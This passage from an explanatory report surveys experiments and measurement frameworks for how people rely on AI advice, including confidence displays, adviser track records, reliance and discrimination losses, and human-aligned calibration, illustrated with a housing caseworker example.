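| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted well to an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to believe an answer only when the AI's confidence was above about 75%. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

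The reversed version, in which high confidence was a sign of error, was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of its participants got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other three conditions.

The confidence signal in this experiment was far more informative than those of real models. Under the researchers' settings, its AUROC was above 0.99 in the first three conditions, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for the models in *EarthRecord*. With a real assistant, many high-confidence answers would be wrong and many low-confidence ones right, so an operator would need more cases to see the pattern.

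### The log-odds model

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that has two parts. One turns the displayed confidence c into v, the participant's own estimate of the probability that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%, and it is negative below 50%. The number b is the participant's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their estimate whatever the display shows. The number w is their sensitivity to the displayed confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, their estimate equals the displayed confidence. If w is 0, they ignore the displayed confidence, and if w is negative, their estimate falls as it rises.

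On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI displayed 50%, they gave it a 65% chance of being right. When it displayed 90%, the log-odds of their estimate were 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or a probability of 89%.

The other part updates b and w after each outcome. It uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

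δ = g − v

new b = b + α(b) × δ

new w = w + α(w) × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The prediction error δ is the difference between what happened and what the participant expected. The learning rates α(b) and α(w) determine how much one outcome changes each number, and these rates can differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose the AI displays 90% confidence and is wrong. The participant had estimated a 0.89 chance that it was right, so δ = −0.89. For wrong answers from the overconfident AI, the average learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). Baseline trust therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and sensitivity falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI displays 90%, the participant gives it an 82% chance of being right instead of 89%.

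An error at low confidence raises w instead. If the AI displays 20% and is wrong, δ and the log-odds of 20% are both negative, so their product is positive. The participant trusts the AI less overall but pays more attention to its confidence, which makes sense because the low figure was a useful warning.

After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. With the underconfident AI, it rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity reached 2.7 to 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one. In that condition, participants who learned the pattern ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, while those who didn't ended at 0.01. The second group had apparently stopped using the confidence figure without realising they could use it in reverse. They changed their baseline trust about as quickly as the others, but when the AI was wrong, their learning rate for sensitivity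 was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the others.

The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements, so it describes the general course of learning better than it describes any one person's choices. It is still useful for the housing office because it separates two problems that need different remedies. A caseworker may trust the assistant too much overall, or she may misunderstand what a change in its confidence means.

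### Learning an adviser's record

Many assistants give no confidence figure, so an operator has to judge them by their record and their arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again.

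The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the adviser's answer. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

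| Experiment | Feedback | The fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the participant was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the participant had right and was confident about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the participant had right and was confident about | 38% | – | 48% |
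| 4 | Yes | One the participant was confident about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

People followed a helpful adviser much more than an unhelpful one when they got feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the change, because the researchers randomly assigned who got it. The first two experiments also differed in feedback, but they took place at different times.

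In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% of people with a helpful adviser who switched to that answer gave up a correct one. Their trust still matched the adviser's record. They had just seen it be right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers turned out to be wrong, so on that evidence switching was arguably the better bet.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from a low level. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, the rate for the AI was 90%, not a significant increase. The third experiment fits this account less well. Feedback reduced reliance on the unhelpful adviser,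 but reliance on the helpful one was also much higher with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). This may be because the feedback also showed participants their own mistakes.

Participants' questionnaire answers sometimes suggested that they had learned more about an adviser than their behaviour showed. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. In the second, without feedback, they correctly reported that the helpful adviser made fewer errors than the others, but were no more likely to follow it.

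These results come from conditions that may favour persuasion. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the model was told to argue for its assigned answer as effectively as possible, even if that answer was false. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake might be less convincing or show more signs of doubt.

### Outcomes and the operator's own knowledge

Both learning studies found that people trust an AI considerably at first and adjust in the right direction when they learn outcomes immediately, but they studied different kinds of learning. Li and Steyvers fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, so their participants could gain only by learning when to believe it. Jones and colleagues did not display the adviser's confidence, and their participants mainly learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was overall.

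Under Li and Steyvers's updating rule, four outcomes are probably too few for people to learn that an adviser is unreliable. This may explain why the studies seem to disagree about how well people learn, since 61% of participants in one experiment still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. If someone starts with the average level of trust in Li and Steyvers's data and the AI displays 50% each time, only baseline trust matters. With the learning rate of 0.46 from the earlier example, four errors in a row then reduce the estimated chance that the AI is right from 65% to 58%, 51%, 45% and finally 40%. The comparison is rough because an estimated probability is not the share of people who follow advice, but even fairly quick learners would still place substantial trust in this adviser.

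The rule also cannot update without an outcome, because calculating the error requires g. Li and Steyvers did not test this prediction, because all their conditions included feedback. The flat results from Jones and colleagues fit it. However, in the first four conversations of their third experiment, people without feedback were more likely to give up their own answer for the AI's when the AI's was true (81%) than when it was false (48%). They often resisted a bad argument but did not then treat its source as less reliable.

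Li and Steyvers removed the participant's own knowledge from the task, but a caseworker usually has a view of the file before she reads the recommendation. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people combine their own knowledge with advice. They asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI advised whether the person was more likely over or under 21. Only some participants received details of the AI's accuracy.

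If an AI judging whether people are over 21 is right 80% of the time for both age groups, then under Bayes' rule its advice multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by four. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is over 21 should move to 80% after advice that the person is, a change of 30 points. Someone who starts at 5% should move to about 17% after the same advice, a change of 12 points. Kovach and colleagues instead found that people moved most when the advice contradicted a confident view, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident view. The pattern was the same whether or not people knew how accurate the AI was, so an accurate belief about an adviser may not be enough to produce an accurate belief about the case.

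Neither learning study tested outcomes like the housing office's, which arrive late or only for some cases. Suppose the caseworker follows 100 recommendations to refuse a grant, and 20 of them are wrong. Eight applicants appeal, and five of them win, months later. If she assumes that every other refusal was right, the assistant appears to be 95% reliable. If she counts only the appeals, it appears to be 38% reliable (three of eight). Its true reliability on these refusals is 80%, and she can't learn that from appeals alone, however carefully she updates her beliefs. She would need to know the correct decision for a representative sample of files, including those where nobody appealed.

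## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

### Stated preferences and actual reliance

An accurate belief about the assistant's reliability helps applicants only if the caseworker acts on it. Several experiments suggest that people's statements about which adviser they prefer or trust poorly predict how they use advice.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments, run with Andreas Kappes, in which 138 and 578 people played an investment game. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice. They also rated their preference between the two kinds of adviser from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average in the first experiment was 57, a slight preference for humans.

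To see how much they used the advice, Musso calculated the weight of advice, a standard measure for answers that are numbers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the caseworker would have set a grant at $1,000 but settles on $1,430 after the assistant recommends $2,000, the weight of advice is 430 / 1,000 = 0.43. The average in Musso's first experiment was also 0.43, and it did not differ between AI and human advisers. The second experiment had the same result.

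People with strong preferences were an exception, and gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. In a later abstract on the same experiments, Musso (2024) concludes that preference and use of advice are independent, which seems too strong given that exception. The wording of the question also mattered, since people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did.

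Other studies found a similar mismatch between which advisers people trust or choose and whose advice they follow. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett report that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but both persuaded them equally in everyday moral dilemmas. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, who followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's. When participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what an AI can do until they see its advice.

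Attitudes to AI may still matter. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when they received AI guidance, but not when they received human guidance, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*. This is a correlation, so the attitude may not be the cause, but it suggests that attitudes could affect how well people use advice even where they do little to predict how much of it people take.

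Weight of advice can't show how well people use advice. An average of 0.43 could mean that everyone moved 43% of the way towards the advice, or that 43% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. Either pattern could be too much or too little reliance, depending on whether the advice was right.

### Eight outcomes and two ratios

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can check whether the operator's first answer, the advice and the final answer are each correct, which gives eight possible outcomes. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying these outcomes. They call them the traditional view (used in ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two).

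| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
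| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first answer, so it can count a wrong decision as over-reliance even when the advice changed nothing.

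In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view to avoid this. They count only the four outcomes in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads a person to abandon a right answer and advice that merely fails to correct a wrong one.

The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis attribute to Cabitza and colleagues, concerns how technology influences a decision and whether that influence helps or harms. It keeps all eight outcomes. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other views, because switching from a wrong answer to right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Studies that report only a rate of over-reliance may therefore be counting quite different things.

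Schemmer and colleagues summarise an operator's behaviour over many cases with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the AI's advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she rejects the advice when her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / disagreements where the advice was right

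relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / disagreements where the advice was wrong

Both ratios are necessary because either one alone is easy to maximise. An operator who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores 0 and 1. An operator who follows 70% of the advice at random will score about 0.7 and 0.3. Following any share of the advice at random gives ratios that add up to about 1, so a total well above 1 is evidence that the operator can tell right advice from wrong.

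Simpler measures lose this information. Eight of the 22 studies in the review reported how often people switched their answers, which counts good and bad switches together. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which reflects whether switches were good or bad but also rises when the AI improves or the questions get easier.

Schemmer and colleagues treat the ratios as a matter of degree and leave each organisation to decide what levels are good enough for its legal, ethical and performance requirements. The housing office could, for example, require caseworkers to reject at least 80% of the wrong advice they disagree with.

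Whether such a target is achievable depends on the type of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever of the human and the AI is right more often. They cite a case in which automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. An operator who always follows the automation is using the best policy, but her relative self-reliance is 0. They accept this limit and intend their ratios for tasks where a substantial share of cases involves systematic errors.

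### A benchmark based on the evidence

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to any definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because an operator doesn't know which it is when she decides. At best she knows how likely the advice is to be right, given the information she has. They therefore compare her with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the operator and the AI are each right in similar cases, and always chooses the option with the better expected outcome.

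Suppose the caseworker and the assistant disagree about 100 files. In 50 of them, strong evidence supports the recommendation, and the assistant is right 90% of the time. In the other 50, the evidence is weak, and the assistant is right 30% of the time. Even a good assistant can be right this rarely, because the 100 files exclude those on which the two agree. Each decision is to grant or refuse, so the caseworker's first answer is right whenever the assistant is wrong.

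If she always follows the assistant, she will get 45 + 15 = 60 files right. If she always keeps her first answer, she will get the other 40 right. Guo and colleagues call the better score, 60, the rational baseline. It is the best score possible with one fixed policy for every file.

A rational decision-maker would follow the 50 recommendations with strong evidence and refuse the 50 with weak evidence. This gets 45 + 35 = 80 files right, which is the rational benchmark. The 20-file difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone can gain by looking at the evidence in each file.

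The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the operator follows the AI:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ her first answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is defined as the rational decision-maker's, which is 50%. An operator who relies more than this over-relies, and one who relies less under-relies.

An operator can follow the right number of recommendations and still choose the wrong ones. To separate these two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate another score, the best result possible at the operator's own reliance level. They rank the disagreements by how much more likely the AI is to be right than the operator, and follow the AI from the top of the list until they have used up her share. With R for the benchmark, R(0) for the baseline, R(m) for this best score at her reliance level, and B for her actual score, the losses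 are:

reliance loss = (R − R(m)) / (R − R(0))

discrimination loss = (R(m) − B) / (R − R(0))

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong files. Their total is 0 for someone who uses the evidence perfectly and 1 for someone who does only as well as the baseline.

The scores can give some errors more weight than others. If the office considers a wrong refusal three times as serious as a wrong grant, it should follow a recommendation to refuse only when the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be right.

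### Four operators, one hundred disagreements

The table applies both sets of measures to four operators who each face the same 100 disagreements. It also shows the scores for the best use of the evidence. Operator A follows half of the strong recommendations and half of the weak ones, chosen at random. Operator B follows all the strong recommendations and 30 of the weak ones. Operator C follows only 20 of the strong recommendations and none of the weak ones. Operator D follows every recommendation. The scores are averages, so some include half a file.

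| | Best use | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations followed | 50 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak recommendations followed | 0 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Files right | 80 | 50 | 68 | 56 | 60 |
| Reliance level | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
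| Relative self-reliance | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0 |

A has exactly the appropriate reliance level, so her reliance loss is 0. But she ignores the evidence and gets 25 files right in each group. The best possible score at her reliance level is 80, so her discrimination loss is (80 − 50) / 20 = 1.5. A loss above 1 means she would have done better by following the assistant on every file.

B gets 45 strong files right, 9 of the 30 weak ones where she follows the assistant, and 14 of the 20 weak ones where she doesn't, for a total of 68. That is the most anyone who follows 80 recommendations could get right, so she has no discrimination loss. Her reliance loss is (80 − 68) / 20 = 0.6.

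C's reliance is as far below the appropriate level as B's is above it, but C loses twice as much. Refusing a strong recommendation lowers the expected number of right answers by 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1), while following a weak one lowers it by 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). This is why Guo and colleagues measure loss in scores instead of reliance levels.

Although A's reliance loss is 0, she would get more files right by following every recommendation if she can't tell strong evidence from weak. Schemmer and colleagues recommend this policy when errors have no recognisable pattern. The appropriate level of 50% is right only for someone who can tell the difference. Learning to do so would get her 30 more files right, compared with 10 more from following everything.

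The example also shows how older definitions can contradict each other, which is one of Guo and colleagues' main complaints. Suppose the 100 disagreements are part of 1,000 files, and that the caseworker and the assistant agree on the other 900, correctly on 820 and wrongly on 80. Alone, the caseworker would get 860 right and the assistant 880. As operator A, with the assistant's advice, she gets 870. She does better than she would alone but worse than the assistant, so she seems to rely on it too little. Under the traditional view, she seems to rely on it too much, because she accepts wrong advice 100 times and rejects right advice only 30 times. On 80 of those 100 files, she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Her main problem in the disagreements is that she chooses poorly which recommendations to follow, and neither comparison shows this.

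Schemmer and colleagues' ratios do reveal it, since A's add up to exactly 1, but they don't show how well anyone could have done. A caseworker who makes the best use of the evidence has a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.875. A supervisor who sees these figures might conclude that she wrongly resists a quarter of the good advice, and encourage her to be more open to it. B is more open to it, with a relative AI reliance of 0.9, but her relative self-reliance is only 0.35, and she gets 12 fewer files right.

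### When well-supported advice is wrong

A person who makes the best possible use of the evidence follows 50 strong recommendations, five of which turn out to be wrong, and in each of those five she gives up a right answer. She also refuses 15 weak recommendations that turn out to be right. The five are over-reliance and the 15 are under-reliance, both by the traditional view and in Schemmer and colleagues' terms. By Guo and colleagues' definition, she has relied on the assistant exactly as much as she should.

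Guo and colleagues have a good case. Nothing in the example distinguishes the five wrong recommendations from the 45 right ones, so the caseworker would need more information to avoid them. Blaming her for them could also make her decisions worse. If she becomes wary and refuses ten strong recommendations at random, on average she will correct one error and introduce nine.

People may well react to outcomes this way. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, participants' preference for the AI's advice weakened when they saw their investments' interim results. The paper argues that these results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Investment returns are unusually noisy, so the effect might be smaller for housing decisions, where the rules settle most cases.

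Guo and colleagues also point out that judging reliance by outcome, such as by counting how often people follow wrong advice, treats close calls and obvious mistakes alike. An operator who follows advice with a 5% chance of being right makes a much worse decision than one who follows advice with a 48% chance, who loses very little even if the advice proves wrong.

Outcomes are also worth counting. Five applicants would have received the right decision if the caseworker had never seen the assistant's advice, and an office that examines only the quality of her reasoning could overlook them. Outcomes are also harder to dispute than the strength of the evidence. The operator, the supplier and the supervisor may disagree about how strong it was, and each has an interest in the answer.

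Checking outcomes is the only way to know whether "strong" evidence means a 90% chance of being right. Suppose 12 of the 50 strong recommendations turned out to be wrong, instead of the expected five. If each had a 90% chance of being right, 12 or more errors would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the label would be suspect. The office would need to change the label, but the caseworker who trusted it would not necessarily be at fault.

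These are reasons to use outcomes to test the evidence ratings, and to use the ratings to judge individual decisions. Over-reliance then means relying on advice more than the available evidence warrants. Someone who follows a well-supported recommendation that proves wrong has made an error but has not over-relied.

The difficult part of this definition is the word "available". Suppose the files for the five wrong recommendations, and no others, each contained a letter contradicting the recommendation. A rational decision-maker would have read the letters and rejected those five recommendations, scoring 85. The appropriate reliance level would drop from 50% to 45%, and the caseworker who followed all 50 recommendations would now count as over-relying, even though her decisions had not changed.

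Guo and colleagues' benchmark assumes a decision-maker who perceives everything in the file perfectly. This is reasonable for an experiment in which participants see one short text, but less so for a caseworker with forty files, who may not have time to open every attachment. If she makes a worse decision because she had no time to read one, a lower caseload might prevent that more effectively than telling her to be more careful.

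### Measuring the losses in real experiments

As the benchmark takes more detail into account, judging by evidence becomes more like judging by outcome. In the extreme case, every file is unique and the past data contain exactly one outcome for each. A decision-maker who knew those data would get all 100 disagreements right, so any error would again count as a failure to use the evidence.

Guo and colleagues faced this problem when they reanalysed three experiments in which nearly every case was different. They calculated the benchmark in two ways. First, they treated the outcomes in the data as fully knowable, which gives an upper limit on what a person could achieve. Second, they grouped similar cases, as the housing example groups files into strong and weak, and tested on held-out data whether the groups were too fine. This second method gives a lower limit. They used the upper limit for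 their main results and report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

Bansal and colleagues had participants answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help overall. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance.

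Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on the AI more than was appropriate, but found that this caused very little loss. Discrimination loss was much larger, because people followed the AI on the wrong questions. They resembled operator A more than operator B, so telling them to rely on the AI less would probably have helped little. The upper-limit benchmark probably exaggerates this loss, since it is calculated as if people could recognise errors that they may have had no way to see. The two benchmarks agree, which makes the general conclusion more credible than the exact size of the loss.

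The framework is of little use when the AI is consistently better than people at the task, as it was in an experiment by Lai and Tan, where participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Always following the AI was almost as good as the best possible combination of human and AI. Under every form of AI advice, participants scored lower than they would have by always following it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

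The losses are also hard to interpret in such cases, because their formulas divide by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. If the assistant in the housing example were right on 48% of the weak files instead of 30%, that gap would shrink from 20 files to 2. Operator A would still get 50 files right, but her discrimination loss would rise from 1.5 to 10.5. Researchers who report these losses should also report the scores used to calculate them.

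Even so, the reanalysis found that participants in that experiment who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced the AI, though their reliance loss was about the same. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people judge when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. It is unclear how it could do this, since the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people compared it with their confidence in their own judgment of each review.

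The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, suggests that some losses arise after a person has judged the evidence. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and an AI's risk assessment, then estimated the probability that each defendant would be re-arrested and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Guo and colleagues put both kinds of answer on one scale and found that the probability estimates beat the human-only baseline, while the yes-or-no predictions only about matched it. Fogliato and colleagues had already found that the same probability did not always lead to the same yes-or-no answer. A caseworker could likewise correctly judge that a recommendation to refuse is only 40% likely to be right, and still refuse the grant.

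## Why a calibrated score can still lead to poor reliance

### When to follow the assistant

If all errors are equally harmful, the caseworker should follow the assistant when it is more likely than she is to be right. To do this, she needs to know how likely the assistant is to be right, given its score on the file, and how likely she is to be right herself. Suppose she is right on 70% of files. If the scores are calibrated, she should follow recommendations that score above 70% and keep her own answer on the rest. If the assistant is overconfident and is right only 70% of the time when it displays 85%, she should follow only recommendations that score above 85%.

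Calibrated scores can look wrong even to an operator who uses them correctly. A score describes all the files that receive it, but it affects her decision only when she and the assistant disagree. Suppose the assistant displays 80% on a group of files and is right on 80% of them, while she is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 38% of the files, with the assistant right on 24% and the operator right on 14%. The assistant is therefore right in only 63% of the disagreements. She will still be right more often if she follows the assistant than if she overrides it. But if she sees "80%" recommendations fail in more than a third of the disagreements, she may conclude that the score is inflated.

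### Accuracy and discrimination together

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate how accurate an operator can be if she applies this rule perfectly. They assume that the log-odds of the AI's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for its right answers and one for its wrong answers. The distance between the centres of the curves, d, is measured in standard deviations and determines the AUROC. A d of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.64, and a d of 2 gives 0.92.

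Let h be the operator's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, and L(p) the log-odds of p. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

r = (L(h) − L(a)) / d − d/2

joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that score below the operator's threshold, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The expression in the first square brackets is therefore the share of cases where she keeps her own answer, and the last term is the share where she follows the AI and it is right.

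Suppose an operator who is right 70% of the time works with an equally accurate AI that has a separation of d = 2. The log-odds cancel, so r = −1, Φ(r) = 0.159 and Φ(r + d) = 0.841. She rejects 16% of the AI's right answers and 84% of its wrong ones. Her joint accuracy is 0.7 × (0.7 × 0.159 + 0.3 × 0.841) + 0.7 × 0.841 = 0.843. The table compares this AI with one that is more accurate but discriminates poorly.

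| | AI with better discrimination | AI with better accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Separation d | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cases in which the operator follows the AI | 64% | 73% |
| AI's accuracy in those cases | 93% | 79% |
| Cases in which she keeps her own answer | 36% | 27% |
| AI's accuracy in those cases | 31% | 63% |
| Joint accuracy | 84% | 77% |

The less accurate AI is more useful to her because its low scores identify most of its errors. Always following the other AI would give her 75% accuracy, and using its scores would add only two percentage points. An operator whose own accuracy is close to chance should follow the AI whatever its score, so discrimination doesn't matter for her.

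The formula doesn't include calibration because Li and Steyvers assume that the operator knows how often the AI is right at each score. If the AI is right 70% of the time when it shows a score of 95%, that score is as useful to such an operator as a score of 70% would be. Calibration matters in practice because most operators don't have this knowledge and take the displayed number more or less at face value.

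The results also depend on the assumption that the caseworker is equally likely to be right whether the AI's score is high or low. That makes the results look better than they would be in many offices, because a file that is hard for the AI is often hard for the caseworker too. If she were right on only half of the 36% of cases she decides herself, joint accuracy would fall from 84% to 77%.

### Five AIs with different discrimination

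Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people. In each of 100 trials, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct colour. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. The formula column in the table comes from putting each group's average unaided accuracy into the formula.

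| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Participants before advice | Formula | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, better discrimination led to better final answers. The AI that was right only 55% of the time also helped people more than the three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had lower AUROC. Participants came close to the formula's figures, but the comparison is rough because the formula assumes a participant's chance of being right is the same on every trial.

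The conditions were favourable because participants received feedback after every trial, which the caseworker does not, and an AUROC of 0.99 is far above that of any model in *EarthRecord*. At 0.85, the highest value there, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 81% for the operator and AI who are each right 70% of the time. That would still be a large gain, but it depends on her using the scores well.

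### Two calibrated judgements that conflict

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a calibrated score can mislead even a sensible operator if nothing restricts how the operator's confidence relates to the AI's.

Their theorem concerns a yes-or-no decision that depends on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether to grant and whether the applicant is eligible. The AI's score here is the probability that the applicant is eligible, not the probability that a recommendation is right. Before seeing it, the operator forms her own confidence that the applicant is eligible. The theorem has four premises:

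- Decisions that match the facts are worth more than decisions that don't.
- The AI's score is perfectly calibrated over all files.
- Applicants are more often eligible when the operator is more confident that they are.
- The operator's policy is monotone. If she would grant at some combination of her confidence and the AI's, she would also grant if either were higher and neither were lower.

The last premise makes her sensible, since it would be odd to refuse an applicant because the evidence of eligibility seemed stronger. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that in infinitely many situations that satisfy the premises, every monotone policy falls short of the best possible one.

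The simplest example in their proof has six equally common combinations of confidence. The table applies this example to 600 housing files, 100 for each combination, and shows how many applicants in each 100 are eligible.

| Caseworker's confidence | AI's score 40% | AI's score 50% | AI's score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (20%) | 20 | – | – |
| Medium (50%) | 20 | 80 | – |
| High (60%) | 80 | 20 | 80 |

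Each judgement is calibrated on its own. Of the 300 applicants the AI scores at 40%, 120 are eligible, and of the 300 in whom the caseworker has high confidence, 180 are eligible. Either of them deciding alone would get 360 of the 600 files right.

The best policy grants in the three groups where 80 applicants are eligible and refuses in the others, which gets 480 files right. But when the AI's score is 50%, this policy grants if the caseworker has medium confidence and refuses if her confidence is high, which no monotone policy can do. The best monotone policy grants in both of these groups and gets 420 right. She loses 60 correct decisions even though the AI's score and her confidence are both calibrated, because the AI's 50% is an average of two very different groups, and her confidence is higher in the group with fewer eligible applicants.

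Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the example is stylised, but one such reversal is enough for the proof. The theorem establishes that calibration does not guarantee good decisions, but finding out how often real scores cause the problem requires empirical study.

### Aligning the score with the operator

A score is human-aligned if there are no such reversals. Whenever the operator's confidence and the AI's are both at least as high in one group of files as in another, the share of eligible applicants must be too. With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal. If no reversal is larger than α, and a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the best monotone policy scores at most 2.5α below the optimal policy. With reversals of up to 2 percentage points, its accuracy is therefore at most 5 points lower.

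One way to get an aligned score is multicalibration, calibrating the score separately within each level of the operator's confidence. In the example, the caseworker would record her confidence first. Where the AI's original score was 50%, the screen would then show 80% if her confidence was medium and 20% if it was high. If she granted whenever the displayed score was above 50%, she would get all 480 files right.

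This takes a lot of data. Three levels of caseworker confidence and eight bands of AI scores make 24 combinations, so even 30 decided files in each would require 720 files. The office would also have to ask caseworkers for their confidence before showing them any advice, which few workplaces do.

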